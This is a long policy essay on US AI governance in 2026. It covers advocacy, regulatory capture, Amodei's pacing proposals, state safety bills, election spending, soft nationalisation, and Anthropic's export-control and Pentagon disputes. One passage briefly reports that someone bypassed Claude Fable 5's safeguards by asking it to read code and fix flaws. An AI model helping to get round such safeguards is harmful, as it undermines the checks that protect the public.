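Outside work, such as open letters, protests and election campaigns, succeeds when politicians expect to lose votes or standing by ignoring an issue. It can also change which proposals look moderate. For example, compulsory testing looks cautious next to a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that the bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development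 until federal rules are in place.

Outside advocates can lose control of their message. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun recalls that the more technocratic parts of the AI safety field hesitated to talk to Sanders or the conservative broadcaster Tucker Carlson, and worried that a mass movement might be destructive. The movement formed anyway, as public anger about data centres merged with alarm over the attack on Hugging Face. But people angry about a data centre may be satisfied with a law on electricity prices, which would do nothing about AI agents that escape control.

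A cause can also become attached to one party. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill. President Trump can veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house, so advocates who helped to defeat Republicans in November may now need Republican votes.

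### How a safety rule can protect large companies

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies his theory to AI companies that call for rules. Such capture does not require bribery. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that it is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials who know they lack expertise ask experts, and many AI experts work for the companies.

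A rule can help large companies even if it treats everyone equally, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. As an invented example, suppose risk assessments, auditors and compliance staff cost any developer $20 million a year. The table shows that cost as a share of revenue under a law that covers every developer and under one that exempts those with revenue below $500 million.

| Developer (invented numbers) | Annual revenue | Cost under a law for all | Cost with the exemption |
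|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $40 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Medium | $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Small | $50 million | 40% | 0% |

Without the exemption, the small developer would bear a burden 800 times as heavy as the large one's and would probably have to close or sell itself. The exemption reduces its payment to zero, but the medium developer is still at a disadvantage because it pays $20 million more than a rival with revenue of $490 million.

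Much therefore depends on how the law measures size. Many AI laws count the computing operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A law based on FLOP might cover the small developer, despite its low revenue, if it adapts a freely available model that another company trained with a lot of computing power. A fixed FLOP limit also covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $40 million today will cost $10 million in four years.

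Exempting small developers answers much of the charge of regulatory capture but makes the law less protective, because a small company may one day build a dangerous model. An exempt company could also catch up while the leading companies wait for their tests to finish. In the race model by Armstrong and his co-authors, developers take weaker precautions when the lead is narrower.

Capture by the largest companies may not be the main danger. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator, but concedes that technology companies have seldom lobbied in recent decades for rules to keep out competitors. It expects many other groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, universities and the media, to put pressure on a regulator.

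### Amodei's proposals and Sacks's replies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called for compulsory testing in June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September, he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Besides embedded evaluators, he wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law made this difficult. He also wanted democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

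David Sacks, a venture capitalist who used to advise the White House on AI, told him to "go ahead", in a reply quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). Sacks argued that Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field and can slow down whenever they like, without a cartel or a new regulator. He added that they already have commercial reasons for caution, because customers avoid unpredictable models and a serious cyberattack would expose the companies to enormous lawsuits. If they refused to slow down until they got the rules they wanted, he would conclude that the essay was another attempt at regulatory capture.

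Sacks is right that a company can act alone, but one that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful company. Two companies that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law, which Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* might prevent a coordinated pause. Lawsuits are also a poor deterrent against the worst outcomes, since a company cannot fully compensate the victims of a catastrophe that costs more than it owns.

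On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a federal law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises its five principles, which would apply to companies at or near the leading edge:

- Companies would assess risks before they start training a new leading model or using it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
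- The government, or testers it approves, would examine models and could block their training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees.
- A company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the regulator could extend the wait.
- Models that reached certain levels of ability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security.

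Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company is testing a 14-day version of the waiting period on itself. These steps partly meet Sacks's challenge to act alone, but they are much smaller than what Amodei wants the law to require.

Sacks replied the same day, asking, "Is Dario unaware of what his own lobbyists have been pushing for?", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He meant a draft bill that was circulating in Congress by mid-October. Sacks says Anthropic wrote it, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his complaint that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. The draft defines a frontier model as any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.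 EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts today's leading models at about 10²⁷, a hundred times the threshold. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* reports that Sacks thinks a start-up that adapts an open model of that size would presumably face the full set of duties.

The low limit is evidence for Sacks's case, because it would burden companies that Amodei's essay leaves out. But it may have an innocent explanation, since the EU's AI Act has used the same figure from the start. Anthropic has long answered the capture charge by pointing to exemptions for small developers in bills it has supported. Sacks himself belongs to an industry that makes its money from start-ups.

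Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, makes the opposite criticism of Anthropic. Common Dreams reports his view that the company's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that contained almost none of what the essay describes. The draft would override some state laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. If he and Sacks mean the same draft, both could be right. A law can cover too many companies while demanding too little of the most dangerous ones, which would suit a large developer very well.

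Anthropic could settle much of the dispute by what it lobbies for next. Bullock proposes that someone write the strong bill Amodei describes and ask whether Anthropic supports it. To answer Sacks's objection, Anthropic could accept a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP or add a revenue test, or else explain what danger the smaller models pose. Amodei has promised to make the five principles one of his top priorities, so Congress should be able to see fairly soon what Anthropic lobbies for.

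Some safety researchers use the word "capture" for a different problem. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that nobody can reliably tell which future models will be dangerous. They fear that case-by-case approval would let companies continue as before with official endorsement. Enforcing the waiting period would also be difficult because, as The New Indian Express points out, a data centre training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

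### What policy experts say about capture

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They asked what regulatory capture would look like in the United States and how companies might bring it about. The experts mostly feared that companies would obtain no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that pursued some goals at the expense of others. Sacks's worry, that strict rules would crush small competitors, was less prominent.

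| Channel of influence | Interviews that mentioned it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, or influencing which problems officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academics, for example through research funding | 10 |
| Managing what information officials receive | 9 |
| Status, which makes officials defer to admired companies | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

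The counts measure how many experts thought of a channel, not how much it changed any law, and some channels are easier to notice than others. The researchers chose interviewees for their expertise, so the sample cannot represent everyone in AI policy. The interviews also took place before most of the laws and election spending described below.

Older research on other industries measures results more directly. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared almost 1,700 public comments on more than 30 proposed federal rules with the final texts. Agencies tended to change the rules in the direction that businesses wanted, but not as other commenters wanted. This does not prove capture, because businesses may have sent better evidence, but it suggests that an advocacy group should not expect much from a written comment alone.

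### Company positions on actual bills

A company's support can help a bill pass, but legislators may have to weaken the bill to get that support. Three state bills show how this has worked.

| Bill | Main requirements | Large AI companies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Safety plans, outside audits and the ability to shut a model down | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic gave qualified support after amendments | The governor vetoed it |
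| California SB 53 (2025) | Published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI wanted the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements | Law since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | At first, a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm; later, duties close to SB 53's | An Anthropic co-founder criticised the first version; Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the final one | Takes effect in January 2027 |

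The advocacy groups Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund were among the sponsors of California's SB 1047, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In July 2024 Anthropic said it would support the bill if it were changed. Legislators then removed a proposed new agency and restricted the state's power to seek penalties before a company had caused harm or an imminent threat. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

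Newsom vetoed the bill anyway, partly because he thought small, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. Opponents had claimed that it would ruin start-ups. The safety groups had given up some of the bill's enforcement powers and received only a lukewarm letter from Anthropic in return. Anthropic can reply that the changes improved the bill and that nobody expected its letter to decide the outcome.

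Anthropic's support did more for SB 53. It endorsed the bill publicly while other companies were still trying to weaken it, which made it harder to argue that no serious developer could operate under the rules. But Anthropic already published much of what the bill required, and legislators had dropped a plan for compulsory outside audits before the final vote. The endorsement probably improved the bill's chances without making it stricter.

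A law of this kind can still stop companies from abandoning their own promises, if it makes the important ones binding. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its own Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. He worries that companies will file one document for the law and follow another in practice.

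In New York, the companies approved the bill after it had lost its strongest part. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after its sponsors agreed to replace the ban on unreasonably risky releases with duties modelled on California's. They also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The new text's one real advantage is that companies can follow similar rules in both states. But advocates who cite the companies' approval as a success should acknowledge that it was for the weaker version.

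Another California bill, SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have rewarded companies for accepting oversight. Private bodies licensed by the state would have certified models, and a developer with a certificate would have had a defence against some lawsuits over harm. But a developer could have shopped for a lenient certifier and then used the certificate in court against people its model had harmed. Amodei now says that complying with safety rules should not protect a company from liability, and Mowshowitz agrees.

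Congress can offer an even larger prize, a national law that stops states from making their own. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, would adopt much of the approach of SB 53 and RAISE, add a power to shut models down in an emergency, and permanently override the states. Mowshowitz's first impression, in *AI #179 Part 2*, is that the bill is a real attempt, but he is reluctant to accept a permanent override of the states in exchange for it. If the responsible official in the Commerce Department did not want to enforce the law, nobody else could. Amodei's second essay says federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, which conflicts with at least part of the October draft that Bullock describes.

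An advocate can judge whether a company strengthened a bill by comparing the text before and after the company endorsed it. The advocate can also check whether the bill requires anything the company was not already doing, and whether the company lobbied for the bill or its chief executive only praised it.

### Election money and subpoenas

AI companies and their investors also try to influence who writes the laws. The political committee Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, mainly from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife. It says the United States needs one national policy because conflicting state laws would slow innovation and help China. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Brockman gave as a private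 person, but voters will probably still consider his position at OpenAI.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group led by two former members of Congress, one from each party, that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic said it did not want to stay out while the other side spent so much, and that good rules would increase scrutiny of companies like itself. The donation gave advocates a way to protect legislators who support safety bills, but it also gave critics a reason to describe the whole dispute as a fight between two groups of AI companies.

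Spending on this scale may work mainly as a threat. A legislator who sees a committee spend heavily against one sponsor of a safety bill may decide not to sponsor the next one, even if the committee loses that race. Bills that are never introduced for this reason are almost impossible to count, as are the research papers that grantees decide not to write.

OpenAI also put legal pressure on advocacy groups in 2025. Elon Musk was suing the company over its plan to change its nonprofit structure, and OpenAI used the lawsuit to subpoena at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. In August, while Encode was campaigning for SB 53, a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to the home of its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Calvin said OpenAI demanded his private messages about the bill. The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, said OpenAI wanted to know which journalists and congressional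 offices the group had talked to about the restructuring.

OpenAI said that several groups had opposed its plans soon after Musk sued, and that it wanted to know whether he was funding or directing them. Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, so a question about its funding was reasonable. Both Encode and the Midas Project said they had received no money from him. It is much less clear why OpenAI needed messages about a California safety bill for the lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, then a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

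Answering a subpoena takes a group with a few employees a lot of time, even if a court later narrows it. The Midas Project's founder said insurers had refused to cover the organisation because of its dispute with OpenAI. A group planning to confront a company should arrange legal help beforehand and assume that a court may read its messages.

### Researchers and advocates

Some people in the field think it does too much research on AI policy and too little advocacy. One advocate counted the staff listed on the public websites of American organisations that favour some regulation of AI and found the equivalent of about 203 full-time researchers and 56 full-time advocates. He argues that policy research helps only when somebody uses it to persuade a decision-maker, so each researcher is less useful when there are few advocates to use their work.

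The argument assumes that legislators' offices have time to meet more advocates. Suppose, as an invented example, that each advocate wins 20 commitments from legislators a year and each researcher makes every advocate 1% more effective. With 50 advocates and 200 researchers, the field wins 3,000 commitments. If 50 researchers become advocates, making 100 advocates and 150 researchers, it wins 5,000. But if legislators' offices only have time to meet 60 advocates, the other 40 achieve nothing and the total stays at 3,000.

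The count is debatable. It treats every policy analyst as a researcher, although many brief officials. It also leaves out researchers in Britain who work on American policy, and including them would make the imbalance larger. The person who made the count ran an advocacy group that most of the field's funders had turned down, so he had a stake in the answer as well as experience of the problem. He estimates that if researchers spent a tenth of their time on advocacy, the ratio would still be almost three to one.

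Defenders of research can point to the dispute over the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. The number was badly chosen, which gave Sacks his best argument, and advocates need someone who can predict which models a limit will cover in three years. Drexler's supporters also courted the public before they had done much technical work, which may have hurt them. But the field already has many general papers on AI policy. With a new Congress about to start work, a researcher who can turn one of them into a clause of a bill and defend it to a sceptical congressional aide is probably more useful than one who writes another general paper.

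### Whether moderation works

Many safety groups in Washington present themselves as ordinary policy institutes that also cover AI, hoping to be heard by officials who would dismiss anyone talking about extinction. The advocate who counted the researchers thinks this fails either way. If officials believe the presentation, the group looks like thousands of other experts and nobody calls it in an emergency, and if they see through it, they stop trusting the group.

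Moderates have the better record of passing laws, since the milder SB 53 became law a year after SB 1047 failed. But the sponsors of SB 1047 may not have wasted their effort, because their bill may have created the opening for SB 53. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend another approach, and SB 53 drew on their report.

A group can make moderate requests this year and still be frank about the danger. Its lobbyist might ask for outside audits and tell the same legislator that audits will probably not be enough. Some offices will refuse to meet a group that says this, but the others will know they were warned when the next incident occurs. A group that hides its view to get a meeting has to keep hiding it at every later one, and its allies may eventually forget what it wanted.

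Different organisations can also divide the work. Casar's demand for a ban lets a more cautious group offer compulsory testing as a compromise. This arrangement fails if the cautious group attacks the campaigners to prove it is reasonable, or if the campaigners denounce every partial law as a betrayal. It also fails if legislators pass the compromise and decide that AI needs no further legislation. Advocates who accept a weak law can guard against that by insisting on a date when Congress must review it and refusing any clause that stops the states from doing more in the meantime.

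## How a state takes control of an AI company, step by step

The law that Amodei wants would have to pass Congress. But a government can also use existing laws to gain a lot of control over an AI company's decisions without taking it over, through contracts, reporting duties, access rights or shareholdings. People often call this soft nationalisation.

The table lists six steps in rough order of how much control the state gains. A government can skip steps or take several at once. If it is a large customer, it can pressure the company at any point by threatening to take its business elsewhere.

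| Step | Legal instrument in the US | Who decides | What the company keeps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | The Defense Production Act's information powers, or a law such as SB 53 | The president or a legislature | Ownership and all decisions about its models | Reports on the largest training runs, 2023 |
| Testing before release | A voluntary agreement, unless Congress makes it compulsory | Formally, the company | The final say on release | The White House's testing framework, 2026 |
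| Conditions on release | Export controls | The Commerce Department | Ownership, and the customers it may still serve | Claude Fable 5, 2026 |
| Priority orders | The Defense Production Act | The president, through an agency | Ownership, payment and its remaining capacity | General Motors' ventilators, 2020 |
| Shareholding | An agreement with the company, or an act of Congress | The government and the company's board | Daily management, and sometimes full control | Intel, 2025 |
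| Seizure | An act of Congress | Congress, then the president | Compensation, and the business itself if the seizure is temporary | American railways, 1917 |

### Reports and voluntary tests

Reports give a government information but no say in what the company does next. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require reports from any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The companies had to describe their safety tests and how they protected the model from theft. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. California's reporting rules are harder to remove because they are in a statute, which only the state legislature can repeal, though Congress could override it.

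In June 2026 Trump issued an executive order asking companies to voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models before release, which led to the White House's unpublished testing framework. A company can legally decline, but doing so could hurt its business. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake* reports that OpenAI delayed the wider launch of its latest model in June because the administration asked it to. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and a member of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, has since threatened export controls against companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*.

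### The order that shut down Fable 5

Cooperating with government testers did not protect Anthropic from a restriction. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI and private testers helped it probe Claude Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in the weeks before the model's release. On 12 June the company received a letter ordering it to suspend all access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States and including its own employees, to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer.

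A US official confirmed in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that the letter came from the Commerce Department. Export controls usually keep chips or weapons technology from foreign buyers, but they also count sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of these powers against a particular AI model. The department can impose export controls by writing to a single company, as it did with Nvidia's chips in 2022. It does not need a judge's permission, and Congress has exempted most of its export decisions from the court review that usually applies to agency decisions.

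Anthropic said the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. The company understood that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It argued that no leading developer could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to everyone. Anthropic had reason to play down the concern because its main product had just gone offline, but the letter gave the public little information to check the company's account against.

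Anthropic did not object to the power to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to rest on a law that sets out a fair, transparent process based on technical facts. The Commerce Department later lifted the controls, and customers began to regain access on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic had assured the government it had made immediate fixes.

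### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that the law has become "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". Its best-known power lets the president require any company that can fill a national defence order to accept it and put it ahead of other work. The company gets paid, and the Act protects it from lawsuits by other customers if it has to delay or cancel their orders. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. In 2020 the first Trump administration used the Act to have General Motors make ventilators.

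The Act also allows the government to collect information from industry and finance new production, but not to seize a company. The original text included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953.

The Act also does not explicitly let a president choose a company's managers, although officials may have considered using it that way. Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law* summarises a Washington Post report that defence leaders discussed whether the Act could help reinstate Jensen Huang after he resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026. One person familiar with the talks said the government could force Nvidia to shift more production to military projects, which would hurt its profits. Nvidia's board brought Huang back on 23 November. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*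 quotes a Pentagon official who denied that the discussions took place, and it is unclear whether anyone threatened Nvidia. But a company that fears priority orders may give way on matters the Act does not cover.

The president could probably use the Act to make an AI company serve the armed forces before other customers, or set aside computing power for them. It is less clear whether he could make a company supply a model without its usual restrictions. Under the Act's regulations, a supplier may turn down an order for something it does not sell, or from a buyer who rejects its regular terms of sale. An AI company could argue that an unrestricted model is a different product. The government could answer that it wants the same model without one clause in the contract. But if the company had trained the model to refuse certain tasks, somebody would also have to retrain it. No court has settled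 the question, although the Pentagon came close to raising it in February 2026.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon cleared Anthropic to support top-secret work, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its terms for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

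In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" wording in every Pentagon contract for AI.

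On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If the company refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The court later pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei replied on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" accept.

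The next afternoon Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The Pentagon issued its formal decision on 3 March. A day later Michael, who had led the Pentagon's negotiations, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

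The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* describes the first rulings. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco sided with the company, but in April the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) refused to suspend the designation under the other law. The appeals court weighed possible financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

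### Why the two courts disagreed

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had denied it a fair process beforehand, and had exceeded its authority under the law it relied on. In the four-page memo that was its whole justification, the government warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic has no technical means of changing or shutting down a model once it is on the Pentagon's systems, and the government no longer disputed this. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

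The D.C. Circuit ruled the opposite way on 25 September, by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* attributes this mainly to the wording of the law before that court, which covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The law before Lin concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. It accepted that the company might have noble intentions but said the definition turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

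The difference in wording explains much of the split, and the majority said it did not dispute Lin's conclusions under the law she applied. But the courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The D.C. Circuit thought the Pentagon had acted because of a contract dispute, since it had done business with Anthropic throughout the company's years of public advocacy on AI safety. Lin inferred a wish to punish the company from what officials said and did, including Hegseth's attack on its "arrogance". Her explanation seems better for the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, which did nothing to protect military systems. The narrower decision to stop using Claude would make sense even without a wish to punish.

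In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked. National Law Review suggests that the ruling could even cover a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay.

For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The ruling does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the government. In April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos, even though the agency is part of the department that had designated Anthropic a risk.

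On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

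### Proposals for public shareholdings

In 2025 the US government took almost 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion in public funding. It received no seat on the board, so it gained little control. A much smaller holding with special rights can give a government more control. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel that year, the US government received a single "golden share" that lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters.

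Altman first suggested to Trump in 2025 that the government might hold shares in AI companies, according to Thubron's *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI and other companies for the benefit of all citizens. Trump said in June that his team would "look into" giving the public a share of AI companies. Sanders wanted the public to own half of companies like OpenAI. Altman met with him but resisted that figure, according to an Associated Press report cited in Next Wave Wire's *Trump Suggests Government Stake in AI, Throwing Curveball at OpenAI IPO Hopes* (2026).

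Under the 5% plan that the Financial Times reported in July, the shares would go into a fund like Alaska's, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. Altman had discussed the idea with Trump, Sanders and the commerce and treasury secretaries, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Floats Giving 5% Stake To Government Amid IPO Race*. Anthropic has proposed that the government tax AI companies and pay the money out to Americans, which would share the profits without making the government an owner.

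When *Time* asked Trump this autumn about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might," according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. At the start of December 2026, these were still proposals, and no company had announced a transfer of shares.

A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation the company is reportedly seeking. If a new safety rule cut that value by a tenth, the public fund would lose $7 billion. Critics quoted by Thubron warn that the government would have a conflict of interest if it owned part of the companies it regulates. Under Sanders's plan, the public would lose $70 billion from the same rule, but if the shares carried votes, the government could use its half of the votes to change the company's policy directly.

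### Seizure, compensation and state monopoly

In April 1952, with the country at war in Korea and steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents stayed on to run the mills for the government. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given Truman the authority to do this. Truman could have tried the requisition power still in the Defense Production Act, but his lawyers considered it too slow.

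In an influential separate opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when Congress has opposed it. If Congress has said nothing, the president's power may depend on the circumstances. Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize factories during strikes in 1947, which weakened Truman's case. A president who seized an AI company today without a new law would have similar difficulty.

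*Youngstown* offers much less protection against the milder steps. Anthropic argued that Trump had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that claim, though it ruled for the company on free speech. A president has more freedom to decide what the government buys than to take someone's property. A court victory might also come too late for an AI company. The Supreme Court returned the mills intact less than two months after Truman took them, but a government could copy a model in hours and would know how it worked even if a judge later ordered the copy deleted.

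Congress can authorise a seizure. President Wilson took over the railways in December 1917 under a law passed the year before. The companies kept ownership, received yearly payments that Congress based on their earlier earnings, and regained control in 1920.

The US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, usually the market price. Taking over a leading AI company would therefore be very expensive. Anthropic's reported valuation is over $900 billion, close to what the United States spends on defence in a year. Taking only the models might cost less, but the government might still have to pay for them, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property. The government usually owes no compensation for export controls or supplier bans, which is one reason it would probably try them first.

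The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went much further than a temporary seizure. It gave a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all the country's fissionable material and nearly all the plants that could make it. It banned patents on atomic weapons. It also made information about how to make weapons or fissionable material secret from the moment it was created, even outside government. Anyone who passed on such information to harm the United States could be executed. Atomic scientists had campaigned successfully against an earlier bill that would have given the armed forces more influence, but they failed to keep the secrecy rules out of the law.

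Private companies still did much of the work. General Electric ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, and Union Carbide ran facilities at Oak Ridge. They earned fees, but the government owned the plants and decided what to make. Congress began to allow private nuclear power in 1954.

A similar monopoly over AI would be harder to create. In 1946 the government already owned almost the whole atomic industry because it had paid for it during the war. Private investors own the AI companies, and millions of people use their products every day. Copies of many less capable models are on private computers around the world. Congress could still create one by law, perhaps after a catastrophe, but it would have to compensate the owners and decide which models were dangerous enough to cover.

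### China's different route

The Chinese government directs private AI companies without owning most of them. Since August 2023, it has required companies to complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The regulator had registered 302 such services by the end of 2024. Registration works much like a licence, since a company cannot legally launch such a service without it.

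A 2024 technical standard shows what officials look for. Companies should test a model with at least 2,000 questions and get acceptable answers at least 90% of the time. They also need at least 500 questions the model ought to refuse, and it should refuse 95% of them. The first category of risk in the standard is content that violates "core socialist values". The standard mostly controls a model's output, so meeting it does little to show whether the model could escape human control.

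The Chinese Communist Party's rules call for a party organisation in any company where at least three members work, and Chinese law requires companies to accommodate it. Outsiders know little about how much these groups influence technical decisions. The state also buys small stakes with special rights. In 2021 state bodies took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to appoint one of its three directors. ByteDance owns TikTok and is now one of China's leading AI developers.

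The Chinese state also influences companies through their access to computing power. Its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme, launched in 2022, builds data centres in regions with cheap electricity, and local governments give companies vouchers towards the cost of computing. In 2025 the internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips, which pushed them towards Chinese suppliers. A company that depends on the state for its licence and some of its computing has good reason to follow informal requests, and it keeps its founders, investors and profits as long as it cooperates.

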